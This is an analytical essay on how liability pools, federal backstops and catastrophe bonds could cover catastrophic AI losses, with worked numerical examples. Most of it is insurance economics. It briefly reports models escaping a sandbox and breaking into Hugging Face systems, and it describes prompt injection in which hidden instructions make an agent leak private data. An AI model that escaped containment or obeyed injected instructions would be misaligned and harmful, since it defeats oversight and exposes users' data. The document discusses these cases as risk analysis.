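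The pool's losses are much smaller in an ordinary year. Gallagher puts them at slightly over $300m for 2025/26. London P&I's share of other clubs' claims was $14.3m, or about 8% of its premium income. The club also has a contractual right to make supplementary calls on its members, and in April 2026 the British regulator allowed it to count $61.6m of this right towards its capital. That amount is equal to almost a third of the club's $192.4m in free reserves. A pool's right to collect future assessments can thus support its solvency, provided that a regulator trusts the members to pay.

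### Terrorism

The American terrorism programme brings in the state much earlier. Before September 2001, commercial property and casualty policies generally covered terrorism. The attacks that month cost insurers about $59bn in 2024 prices, of which reinsurers paid about two-thirds. Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism from their policies. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover but lets most customers refuse it.

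The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes how the programme divides losses between insurers and the government. The treasury secretary must first certify an attack as terrorism, and insured losses from certified attacks must reach $200m in the year. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the previous year in the lines of business the programme covers. Above the deductible, the government pays 80% of losses and the insurer pays 20%.

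Suppose an insurer earned $1bn in premiums from those lines and an attack costs it $700m. It pays the first $200m as its deductible. Of the other $500m, the government pays $400m and the insurer $100m, so the insurer bears $300m in all. The deductible depends on an insurer's premiums, not on where its customers are. An insurer with every customer in Manhattan has the same deductible as one that earns the same premiums across the rural Midwest, although a single attack could hit all the Manhattan insurer's customers at once.

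The programme covers losses up to $100bn a year, counting both the insurers' and the government's payments. Above that, the Act provides for proportional cuts in what policyholders receive, so the rule for dividing a shortfall is set in advance.

No treasury secretary has certified an attack, so the government has never paid a claim. Insurers earned about $64.1bn in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025, but the government charges them nothing in advance for its share of the risk. If it did pay, the Act would require it to recover some of the money through surcharges on commercial policyholders, and would allow it to recover more the same way.

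Congress meant the programme to last three years but has renewed it four times, and it now expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House of Representatives voted by 373 to 15 to renew it again, according to the American Public Power Association, and senators have offered their version as an amendment to a defence bill. InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) reports that, from 2029, the House bill would also raise the size of loss needed for certification. Similar changes in earlier renewals, together with growing premiums, have generally reduced the government's exposure. A state backstop can therefore shrink as private insurers recover, even if it is hard to abolish.

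### The state as last payer

Tran observes that governments often have to act as reinsurer of last resort for disasters on a nuclear scale, but questions whether public money should underwrite a private technology that does not clearly produce a public good. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100bn of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover, as they did after the September 2001 attacks. That is a good reason for the state to keep insurance available, but it doesn't show that the state should do so without charging for it.

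The state could charge the members an annual fee for covering losses they can't pay. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that one of the three developers causes a $100bn accident. The members pay everything they have, $67bn, and the state pays the other $33bn. The state's expected cost is $33m a year. If the developers' chances of causing such an accident are in the usual 1:2:3 ratio, A would owe $5.5m, B $11m and C $16.5m. The state could reasonably charge more, since it would have to pay in a year when the economy might already be weak. But the one in 1,000 figure is hard to verify. If the true chance were one in 100, the fee should be ten times as high, and even a long run of years without an accident would do little to show which figure was right.

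If the state recovered the money afterwards, as the terrorism programme would, it wouldn't need that estimate. But like insurance guaranty funds, it would collect mostly from the survivors, so A and B would pay for C's mistake.

The state can also impose conditions instead of charging for coverage. The US Department of Energy covers the full liability of the contractors that run its nuclear facilities, up to $16.6bn per accident. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department can fine contractors for safety violations, and that employees who knowingly break the rules can face criminal penalties. Such penalties don't require anyone to estimate the risk of a rare disaster, but they work only if inspectors can recognize a violation.

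Whether a free backstop makes developers careless depends partly on where it begins. Suppose a safety measure costing $40m a year would halve the chance of the $100bn accident. It would prevent $50m of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. If the three developers act together and care only about their average cost, their decision depends on how much of that $50m they would save:

| State's role | Members save, $m a year | Do they buy the measure? |
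|---|---|---|
| None, so victims bear the excess | 33.5 | No |
| Free cover above $67bn | 33.5 | No |
| Free cover above $24bn | 12 | No |
| Cover above $67bn, with a fee that tracks risk | 50 | Yes |

Free cover that starts where the members' money runs out does not change their saving. It moves the excess loss from victims to taxpayers, which may well be an improvement. Free cover that starts at $24bn is worse, because it pays for losses the members could have paid themselves. Critics of Price-Anderson make a similar complaint, calling its liability limit an unjustified subsidy that shields the industry from the cost of the worst accidents. Its supporters reply that the scheme gives victims an assured source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide as quickly, and both sides could be right.

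The table leaves out a developer's lenders and large customers. If they expect the state to pay for any disaster, they have less reason to ask whether the developer is safe. The evidence described earlier fits this worry, since shareholder-owned insurers held riskier investments after states introduced insurance guaranty funds. In banking, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache studied 61 countries between 1980 and 1997, and reported in 2002 that explicit deposit insurance tended to make crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak. Countries with fragile banks may have been quicker to adopt deposit insurance, so it may not have caused all of the difference.

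American nuclear power is a more encouraging case, because its safety improved greatly while the liability limit was in force. But regulation and peer review may explain that improvement, and an operator has its own reason to prevent a meltdown, since it would lose the reactor. We can learn little from the terrorism programme, because the owner of an office building doesn't decide whether terrorists attack it. An AI developer is more like a bank in that it chooses how much risk to take and keeps the profits if nothing goes wrong, so a free guarantee would probably be more dangerous for AI than it has been for terrorism.

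## Proposals for AI liability pools

The American backstops for nuclear accidents and terrorism both sit above private insurance, but frontier AI developers have very little private insurance. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (September 2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a market that is mostly pulling back. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and by April state regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving any "actual or alleged" use of AI, so a company could lose its cover if a lawsuit merely alleged that it used AI.

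Companies whose policies have no such exclusion can't be sure of their cover either. According to Trout and colleagues, most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from policies that don't mention AI and aren't priced for it. Companies with these policies may not learn what they cover until they make a claim.

Some insurers sell dedicated AI cover. Munich Re, for example, pays when a model performs below the level it agreed with the customer. But the specialist products that CSIS describes cover at most $50m per customer, or 0.4% of the $12bn accident in the worked case. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300m in late 2025.

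Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5bn copyright settlement. In its October 2026 prospectus, the company warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that insurers might lack the expertise, as well as the capacity, to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*), and more capital would not supply that expertise.

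The insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS quotes, think such worries will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. That seems plausible for ordinary claims, but the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and developers could cause a catastrophe sooner.

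No pool of frontier developers appears to exist yet. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, was still arguing for one on 22 September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives instead. A captive is an insurer that a company owns to cover itself, so it spreads no risk to other developers, though it may buy reinsurance.

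### Six proposals

The table compares six designs. Friedman proposes shared residual liability; Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose a developers' mutual; Stetler proposes three tiers of cover; and Afroze proposes a pool for each industry that uses AI. Reti and Weil (2026) propose catastrophe bonds in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, and CSIS proposes a staged federal backstop.

| Proposal | Members | Trigger | First payer | Sharing formula | Reason to take care | Last payer |
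|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability | All frontier developers, by law | A loss larger than the responsible firm can pay | The responsible firm | Compute, parameter count and revenue | Pressure from peers; smaller shares for less risky firms | The other developers |
| Developers' mutual | A few leading developers | A catastrophe of a listed kind | The mutual | Premiums based on risk; division of calls still open | Standards, incident reviews and joint research | Possibly the state |
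| Three tiers | Frontier developers | Recurring losses for the pool, extreme ones for the state | Private insurers | An industry-run pool | Safety standards as a condition of cover | The federal government |
| Sector pools | AI vendors and large users, by law | Harm that meets the pool's criteria | The sector's pool | Scale of use and safety practices | Lower contributions; recovery from members at fault | Reinsurers |
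| Catastrophe bonds | Developers that issue bonds | A court award, a measurable event or an industry-wide loss | Bond investors | Each developer pays its own investors | A surcharge based on a safety index | The developer, above the bond's value |
| Staged backstop | Developers and insurers | An official declaration of an AI catastrophe | Private cover | Assessments on the industry | Private money pays before public money | The federal government |

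Several people behind these designs have a stake in the market. Kvist and Dattani, like Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which requires its insurance customers to meet a safety standard named after it. AIUC also led the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues. The report's other contributors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, which are obvious candidates to join a pool. Not every contributor endorses every claim. Fathom, which sponsored CSIS's work, developed the idea of licensing private bodies to verify AI systems, and CSIS recommends doing so.

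These interests all favour more insurance and auditing, which is a reason for caution about predictions that insurers will make developers safer. They matter less for the sharing rules, because anyone can check the arithmetic.

### Friedman's formula

Friedman proposes a statute that would make all frontier developers liable for any damages one of them can't pay. Each would owe a share in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from inputs such as computing power, parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model) and revenue from AI. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter version of the proposal, gives only computing power and revenue as examples. Friedman's model is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits and charges banks according to both financial and risk measures.

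Suppose the formula takes a simple average of each developer's share of the three inputs, and the shares are as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Parameter count | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Revenue | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Average | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Actual share of expected losses | 17% | 33% | 50% |

The formula ranks the developers by risk in the wrong order, because A is the largest developer and also the safest. After C's $31bn accident, A would pay $15bn of the $24bn shortfall and B would pay $9bn. If shares were based on actual riskiness, A would pay $8bn and B would pay $16bn. The formula's result is much closer to a split by capacity to pay ($16bn and $8bn), which is a sensible way to spread a shortfall but doesn't measure risk. The two results are close because the developers with the most compute and revenue here also have the most money.

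A firm that spends more on safety would not pay less. If C bought the testing that cuts its accident rate from 3% to 1%, its compute, parameter count and revenue would not fall, so neither would its share. C might even pay more, because testing uses compute. If testing raised C's total compute by 5%, C's part of a $10bn shortfall at A would rise from $4bn to about $4.04bn.

C could reduce its share by training a smaller model or selling less. The formula therefore discourages scale, which is useful if larger deployments cause more harm, but it doesn't reward a developer for doing the same work more carefully. It could also reward C for finding a way to build an equally dangerous model with half the compute, since C's share would fall. Friedman similarly warns that regulation based on a fixed parameter threshold could soon miss dangerous models, because new designs may need fewer parameters.

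The formula could include a developer's past incidents and its results from safety evaluations and security audits. But someone would then have to inspect the developers and judge the evidence, whereas compute and revenue are fairly easy to verify. Bank regulators can also compare their measures with a long record of bank failures, but there is no such record for AI.

Even a perfect measure of riskiness would give C little direct reason to buy the testing, because the formula applies only when another developer runs out of money. Suppose A has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a loss $10bn larger than it can pay. With shares based on actual riskiness, testing would cut C's share of that $10bn from $6bn to $3.3bn. This would save C an expected $2.7m a year, while the testing costs $150m.

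Pressure from the other developers is a much better argument for Friedman's plan. After a $12bn accident, C would pay its $7bn, and A and B would owe the other $5bn. C's testing would save C $140m a year and save A and B a combined $100m. The testing would cost C only $10m a year more than it saves C, so A and B could gain a great deal by paying the difference or pressing C to test. Friedman expects firms to respond this way, by agreeing on safety practices and sharing tools that make models behave as intended. He suggests an antitrust exemption to remove doubt about whether they may do so. Paying or pressing C would still work only if A and B could tell whether C had done the testing.

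### When the other developers start paying

In Friedman's simplest version, the others pay nothing until the responsible firm has spent all its own money. This limits moral hazard, because the firm's whole wealth acts as a deductible. If the others instead started paying once a firm had used up half its capacity, C would pay only $3.5bn after its accident, and testing would save it $70m a year instead of $140m. A and B would then have to contribute at least $80m to persuade C to test.

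The drawback is that the scheme pays nothing until a developer fails. Friedman worries that the failed firm might have been close to an important safety discovery, or that its staff and technology might go to a less careful company or a foreign competitor. Victims could also have to wait while courts established that the firm had no money left.

It may be hard to define when a developer has exhausted its funds. Anthropic had $131bn on hand when it filed its prospectus, but it also had commitments of roughly $800bn for computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It could pay a $100bn judgment from its cash, so its rivals would owe nothing, yet the payment might leave it unable to meet those commitments. The law would have to specify which debts come first and whether a wealthy parent company's money counts as the developer's.

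Friedman considers other triggers: a fixed amount, a percentage of the firm's capacity, or a decision by a public authority. He would also consider keeping exhaustion as the default, with exceptions for special cases. A fixed amount is easy to apply, but $5bn would be an eighth of what A can pay and almost three-quarters of what C can pay. A public authority could rescue a firm whose failure would be dangerous, but every failing developer would then try to convince the authority that its research was indispensable. To limit moral hazard under these triggers, Friedman suggests denying government grants and legal protections to firms that use the scheme and making them repay their peers.

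Friedman's plan prevents safe developers from leaving the pool and uses inputs that are hard to misreport. It leaves open whether the shares are fair and doesn't limit what a careful member might owe for a reckless one. Friedman acknowledges that it also does nothing if courts rarely hold developers liable. If all the developers run out of money, victims bear the remaining losses.

### A mutual owned by the developers

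Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose that AI developers own an insurer together, which would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and fund joint research. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, they cite as a precedent the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build with brick and helped improve firefighters' equipment.

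Trout argued in 2025 that developers probably wouldn't form such a mutual unless the law required them to carry insurance. He prefers to require only a few leading developers to carry cover, of about $2bn or more each, and only for certain catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. Developers could not meet the requirement with their own captive insurers, because a captive would do little to change their reasons for racing or to fund research that helps competitors.

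Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6–10% of the limit. He thinks the market would probably fail to supply cover much above $500m. Even if an insurer sold $2bn of cover at that rate, A would pay $120m to $200m a year for expected claims of $20m. A mutual could be much cheaper because it returns any surplus to its members. Trout would combine this incentive with a threat that the government could force insurance companies to cover the developers jointly if they didn't form a mutual.

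The size of the cover matters for safety. Suppose C must buy cover at a price that tracks its risk. With a limit of $100m, testing would cut C's premium by $2m a year and its expected damages by $140m. Together, these savings are less than the $150m cost of testing, so C would not buy it. With a limit of $2bn, the premium would fall by $40m, and C would buy the testing. Any limit above $500m would be enough. In this example, Trout is right that a large requirement for a few firms can work where a small one for many firms would not.

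C would have no financial reason to join voluntarily. After its $12bn accident, the mutual would pay $2bn, but C would still owe $10bn and lose its entire $7bn. The cover would help the victims, who would receive $9bn instead of $7bn.

A new mutual would also need money before it had collected many premiums. Actuarially fair premiums for $2bn of cover would total $120m a year for the three developers, so a single accident would use up about 17 years of premiums. The members would have to supply capital at the start or promise to pay calls. Trout and colleagues think established insurers and reinsurers should take part, but don't expect them to provide most of the capacity. They leave the full design to a later paper, so the division of calls, the distribution of votes and the terms for admitting new members remain open.

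A single insurer for the whole industry has more reason to invest in prevention than competing insurers do, because a competing insurer that helps a customer become safer may lose that customer to a cheaper rival. But under a negligence rule, courts tend to judge a company's care by comparing it with normal practice in its industry. Trout warns that a mutual covering every leading developer could therefore keep its members' liabilities low by keeping normal practice undemanding. It would have more reason to bring careless members up to the standard than to raise the standard itself. Trout favours strict liability partly for this reason.

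Of the private designs, the mutual best encourages care and honest reporting, provided that members actually inspect one another. Its weakness is that the people enforcing the rules would answer to the companies that have to follow them.

### Pools for more ordinary losses

Afroze's pools would cover companies that supply AI and companies that use it, starting with finance, human resources and healthcare. Membership would be compulsory above a certain scale, such as 10,000 employment decisions a year. Members would elect the board, and professional managers would handle claims. The formula for contributions would be public, so members could see how much they would save through measures such as having people review the system's decisions.

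Victims would claim directly from the pool without proving fault. The pool would pay them, then recover the money from any member that had been negligent or broken the pool's rules. In cases like the earlier one of the hospital group and the developer, patients would not have to wait while the two companies argued about who was responsible. If neither had done anything wrong, all the members would share the loss.

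The pools would divide large losses in layers. If a medical system caused $600m of harm, the healthcare pool would pay the first $50m, all the pools together would pay the next $450m, and reinsurers would pay the last $100m. For a $12bn accident, reinsurers would have to pay $11.5bn, more than three times as much reinsurance as the shipowners' clubs have managed to buy. Afroze's design therefore seems better suited to discrimination by hiring systems or mistakes in diagnosis than to the catastrophes that worry frontier developers.

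Compulsory membership limits adverse selection, and the adjustable contributions and recoveries give members reason to be careful. But Afroze does not settle how to divide contributions between a vendor and the companies that use its product, which could be the most contentious question on a board that represents both. Afroze would also let a pool suspend cover for members with poor safety practices. The people most exposed to careless companies would then lose their protection, unless the pool kept paying those members' victims.

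Stetler proposes an industry pool for recurring losses that are not catastrophic, with compulsory private insurance as another tier and federal reinsurance for extreme events. Recurring losses are the easiest to price from members' claims records, but large developers least need to share them, since a company with $40bn can absorb a bad year of small claims. Pooling helps most with rare, large losses, which Stetler assigns to the government. The government would then have to set conditions that keep developers careful about catastrophes. Stetler's proposed eligibility criteria, which officials could adapt over time, might do this if officials could keep up with the technology.

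### Catastrophe bonds

Reti and Weil, writing in the online publication AI Frontiers, propose bringing in money from investors. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell bonds to investors and hold the money they paid. The developer would pay the investors a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the entity would release some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose whatever was released. Otherwise, they would get their money back when the bond ended.

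The entity already holds the money, so nobody has to worry that a member won't pay its share. But this protection is expensive. Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand a coupon of 10–14%, five to seven times the expected loss. If five developers each paid $10m a year, the bonds could provide about $350m to $500m of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3bn–$5bn within years, which would still cover less than half of a $12bn accident.

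At these prices, only B would have a good reason to buy a small bond voluntarily. With the risk tolerances assumed earlier, A would pay at most about 4.3 times the expected loss for a small amount of cover, and B up to about 14 times. C would gain nothing from a bond, for the same reason it gains nothing from the mutual's $2bn. Reti and Weil suggest regulators could make the bonds compulsory.

The bonds could pay out on three kinds of trigger:

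- A court award would match the harm closely, but victims might wait years for the money.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would bring faster payment.
- Total AI losses across the industry would avoid disputes about which company was responsible, but would weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

An incident in July 2026 shows how difficult it would be to choose the right measurable event. Models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped a sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to CSIS, the models did not touch any customer data. A bond that paid whenever a model gained unauthorised access to outside computers might have released hundreds of millions of dollars for an event that caused little direct damage. As a compromise, Reti and Weil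 suggest that the event should move the money into a protected account, and that a court should later decide whether to release it.

To reward care, they would add a surcharge to each developer's coupon based on an independent safety index. This improves on Friedman's formula because a developer could lower its price by improving its practices, without shrinking. But nobody has built the index yet. Trout and colleagues argue that bonds can't replace setting standards and inspecting companies, since investors know far less about a model than its developer does. They also note that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

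Reti and Weil think a failure to sell the bonds would be informative, since it might mean that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. But investors might also refuse to buy them because they don't understand the product, or because an AI catastrophe would hurt their technology shares at the same time. Some could protect themselves by betting against those shares. The arrangement is otherwise stable, since each developer pays for its own cover and doesn't depend on the others to stay.

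### A staged federal backstop

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents, and state and federal officials would map which losses insurers exclude. Congress could then decide how large a loss must be before public money covers it. Private insurance would pay first, then an industry fund financed through assessments, and the government would cover losses beyond that.

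CSIS sometimes compares the plan to the terrorism programme, but elsewhere it prefers the nuclear scheme, arguing that the terrorism programme works as a subsidy and may have encouraged carelessness. The choice greatly affects how much the industry would pay. CSIS attributes to Trout and colleagues a sketch in which private cover pays about $500m and an industry pool pays in the low tens of billions. These amounts are close to those Trout and colleagues give for the nuclear scheme, and they describe the proportions in their own AI diagram as illustrative. With a $20bn industry pool, C's $12bn accident would cost taxpayers nothing, and a $100bn accident would cost them $79.5bn.

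The nuclear scheme also has a clear list of members and a fairly obvious trigger, because the locations of the reactors are known. CSIS points out that a flaw in one AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies in different places, with no common regulator. Congress would have to define which failures count, how large the combined loss must be and who can declare a catastrophe. Vague wording could delay payment for years. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4bn of losses, and did not settle until January 2024.

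The plan meets one important demand, since developers and insurers would have to lose a great deal of their own money before the government paid. It leaves open how developers and insurers would divide the industry's layer of losses, and whether companies that use AI should contribute too.

CSIS argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers could manage without it, because it would never pay out. But, as noted earlier, a guarantee can make developers and their lenders less careful even if nobody ever claims on it.

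Trout and colleagues suggest that developers should pay premiums, meet security requirements and be more open in return for a guarantee. They also suggest that the government could share summary scores from its classified tests of whether models help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Private evaluators could not produce these scores. A pool could use the scores to set C's premium without relying on C's own account of its risk.

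## Whether the conditions for pooling hold for advanced AI

All of these proposals depend on the developers not having their worst years at the same time. If accidents are independent, the chance that A, B and C all have one in the same year is about six in a million. Suppose instead that one shared flaw has a 1% chance each year of causing accidents at all three. To keep each developer's accident rate the same as before, we can assume that A has no other accidents, while B and C have additional, separate chances of about 1% and 2% a year.

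| | Independent accidents | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss a year | $0.72bn | $0.72bn |
| Chance of a $36bn year | 0.0006% | 1% |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | $13.3bn | $36bn |
| Standard deviation of A's cost under an equal split | $0.97bn | $1.37bn |
| Total risk-adjusted cost a year with shares by tolerance | $1.12bn | $2.10bn |

With the shared flaw, the pool's worst years cost as much as the three developers' separate worst years added together, so pooling has no benefit by that measure. An equal split makes A's costs more uncertain than they would be alone, when their standard deviation is $1.19bn. However, the risk-adjusted costs in the last row are lower than the $6.71bn total without a pool. Most of the gain from pooling remains because A can still bear a loss more easily than C can.

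### How likely a shared flaw is

According to Trout and colleagues, more than 80% of AI deployments depend on three providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this concentration worries insurers because a faulty update, a security hole or a regulator's order to withdraw a model could affect every company that uses it at once. Insurers also have no measure comparable to a storm's wind speed from which to estimate the damage.

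This evidence applies mainly to pools of companies that use AI, such as the ones Afroze proposes. In a pool of developers, if developer A's model fails at 1,000 hospitals, that is one accident at A. Concentration makes the accident larger, but it doesn't make developer B's model fail too.

All three can fail together only if they share a weakness. One candidate is what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", an agent's combined ability to read private data, take in untrusted content and send messages outside. An attacker can hide instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send out the private data. The weakness comes from how companies set up their agents, so it can affect products built on any developer's model. Leung and colleagues report that filters stop about 95% of known attacks of this kind, which isn't enough when an attacker can keep trying.

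Developers also rely on much of the same ordinary software. Trout and colleagues note that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. An attacker with a similar tool might use one flaw against several developers. None of this establishes a probability of 1%, but it makes a probability of six in a million very hard to believe.

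Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from the failure of upstream model providers. This protects insurers, but a developers' pool can hardly exclude failures of its own members' models. For accidents with a common cause, the pool could instead set members' shares of the loss according to their capacity. It could also spend heavily on finding shared flaws, since finding one would protect every member.

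### When sharing makes every member worse off

So far, every accident has cost a fixed amount. Real accidents would vary in size, and a few could be enormous. A common model for such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an accident costs more than x is

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α

where m is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, point out that the average of past losses then never settles down. It keeps growing as the record gets longer, because of rare, gigantic losses.

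*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proves that if pool members are alike and their losses are independent and follow a Pareto distribution with infinite mean, sharing the losses raises each member's chance of having to pay more than any given amount. Anyone who prefers smaller losses to larger ones should therefore keep their own, even if they are not risk averse.

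Sharing has two opposite effects on a member's chance of a large loss. In a pool of n members with equal shares, each member pays towards n times as many accidents. But one accident costs a member more than x only if the whole loss exceeds nx, and losses above nx are n^α times as rare as losses above x. If accidents are rare, pooling therefore multiplies a member's chance of paying more than x by about n^(1 − α). With three members, that chance falls by about 42% if α is 1.5 and rises by about 47% if α is 0.65.

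Suppose every developer is like B, with a 2% chance of an accident and $20bn to pay for it. Accidents cost between $1bn and $90bn, and α is 0.65 across that range.

| Developers sharing equally | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each owes more than $20bn in a year | 0.29% | 0.36% | 0.42% | 0.46% | 0.01% |

Each member's chance of ruin rises as the pool grows to four developers, then falls when a fifth joins. With five members, each owes at most $18bn for any one accident, so ruin requires at least two accidents in a year. Developers would gain from a pool of five, but none wants to start one because a pool of two would leave its members worse off.

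*Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) uses this kind of difficulty to explain why insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes or join reinsurance markets, even when those markets have enough capacity to share the risk fully. Nondiversification traps can arise when losses have heavy tails and insurers have limited liability. A central agency may then help just by getting all insurers to join at once.

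No loss is infinite, because there is only so much money in the world. The table already includes a limit on losses, but the limit helps only when enough members join. If an accident could cost $1tn, a single one could ruin every member of a pool with fewer than 50. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, prove that with a high enough cap on losses, sharing still raises the chance of paying at least a given amount, for any amount up to a certain level. They also show that a risk-averse firm with limited liability still prefers to keep its own loss.

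Pooling works better with a low cap on shared losses. If three developers share only the first $12bn of each accident and leave the rest with the firm that caused it, each one's chance of owing more than $20bn falls to 0.23%, which is better than with no pool. The heavy tail, however, stays with the responsible firm and its victims. Friedman's plan instead shares the part of the loss that the responsible firm can't pay, which is where the heavy tail is.

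In Chen and colleagues' market model, firms with such losses never divide them, although they may swap whole losses. Outsiders without such losses who tolerate more risk can still take on some of them, to everyone's benefit. A developer may therefore do better to share its heaviest losses with reinsurers, bond investors or the state than with other developers.

*Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (Miao, Chen and Li, 2026) studies losses with both heavy tails and common shocks. In its model, each member's loss is its own risk multiplied by a factor that affects everyone, which for AI might be how much of the economy relies on the technology. If that factor has a heavy enough tail, sharing losses in fixed proportions can't reduce the amount members must hold to cover their losses with any given probability. The same is true of conditional mean risk sharing, the rule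 that satisfied all four fairness axioms earlier.

Nobody has enough records of large AI losses to estimate their tail index. Chen and Wang cite estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for both cyber losses and nuclear accidents, two of the closest comparisons. Nuclear operators still have a pool, but it limits how much each reactor's owner can owe. An AI pool without such a limit would be much riskier.

### A pool with very few members

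The American nuclear scheme has 95 reactors, while an AI pool might have three to five developers. If 95 independent developers each had a 2% chance per year of a $12bn loss, the pool could expect about two accidents a year. With equal shares, the standard deviation of each member's annual cost would be $0.17bn, compared with $0.97bn in a pool of three. Members of the large pool could treat accidents as a regular expense, while members of the pool of three would pay nothing in most years and occasionally face a bill of at least $4bn each.

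A small pool also gathers experience slowly. Nuclear insurers estimate that a serious incident occurs about once in 400 reactor-years, which 95 reactors can test in a little over four years. Five developers would need 80 years to collect as much experience, and by then data from the early years would be useless as a guide to current risk.

Unequal size makes the pool fragile. A provides $40bn of the three developers' combined $67bn. If A left, the others could pay only $27bn between them, so A could demand almost any terms.

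Ibragimov, Walden and Jaffee, in *Equilibrium with Monoline and Multiline Structures*, find that separate insurers, each covering one class of risk, will serve markets where risks are few, unequal or correlated. The risks of large AI accidents probably have all three features, which supports Trout's case for a specialised mutual. Such an insurer could fail without endangering anyone's home insurance, but it would have no premiums from other business to help cover its losses in a bad year.

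Small numbers do have the advantage noted earlier, that each member has more reason to watch the others.

### What the loss records contain

Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but it isn't among the 20 largest causes of claims in the insurer Allianz's data. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that Allianz attributes this to insurers filing many AI losses under cyber, directors' liability or product liability. Most insurers can't yet track them separately.

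Counts of incidents and lawsuits vary widely. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, in which companies that only deploy AI barely appear. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re reports more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025. The number grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). This rapid growth started from a small base and is little help in estimating how often a developer will cause a $12bn loss.

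Leung and colleagues examined what insurers say they will cover by comparing 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, which gave 1,430 combinations. Insurers took a position on 461 of these in their public materials. They offered cover in about 53% of the 461 and excluded it in 20%, and the rest were unclear. The researchers treat the 53% as an upper limit because they relied mostly on marketing material rather than contracts.

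The study also judged threats against six conditions for insurability. Hallucination, in which a model confidently produces false information, met all six. The failure of a widely used foundation model met only three, because the losses would not be independent or have a clear maximum, and customers wouldn't pay a premium high enough for the worst case. No insurance product in the study covered such a failure across many customers.

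Leung and colleagues think mutuals and similar member-owned insurers could form fairly soon in industries whose firms use AI in similar ways. Members would keep the small, regular losses and buy reinsurance for the large ones. Leung and colleagues expect reinsurance pools, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop to take longer. But firms that use AI in similar ways may well depend on the same model. Their pool would then concentrate correlated losses, and it would need reinsurers to accept a risk that many insurers want to exclude.

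Better records would help, but they would soon be out of date. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, as Trout and colleagues estimate, then by the time a claim settles after two years, current agents can complete tasks 64 times as long as the agent in the claim could. The worst incidents have also become more serious. Trout and colleagues contrast a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 with lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

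Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, replies that insurers have never waited for complete loss records. They covered satellites before there was any history of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. An insurer only needs a price at which it is willing to offer coverage. It can charge more when a developer's models are hard to evaluate, and review the price after a major change, such as a new frontier training run.

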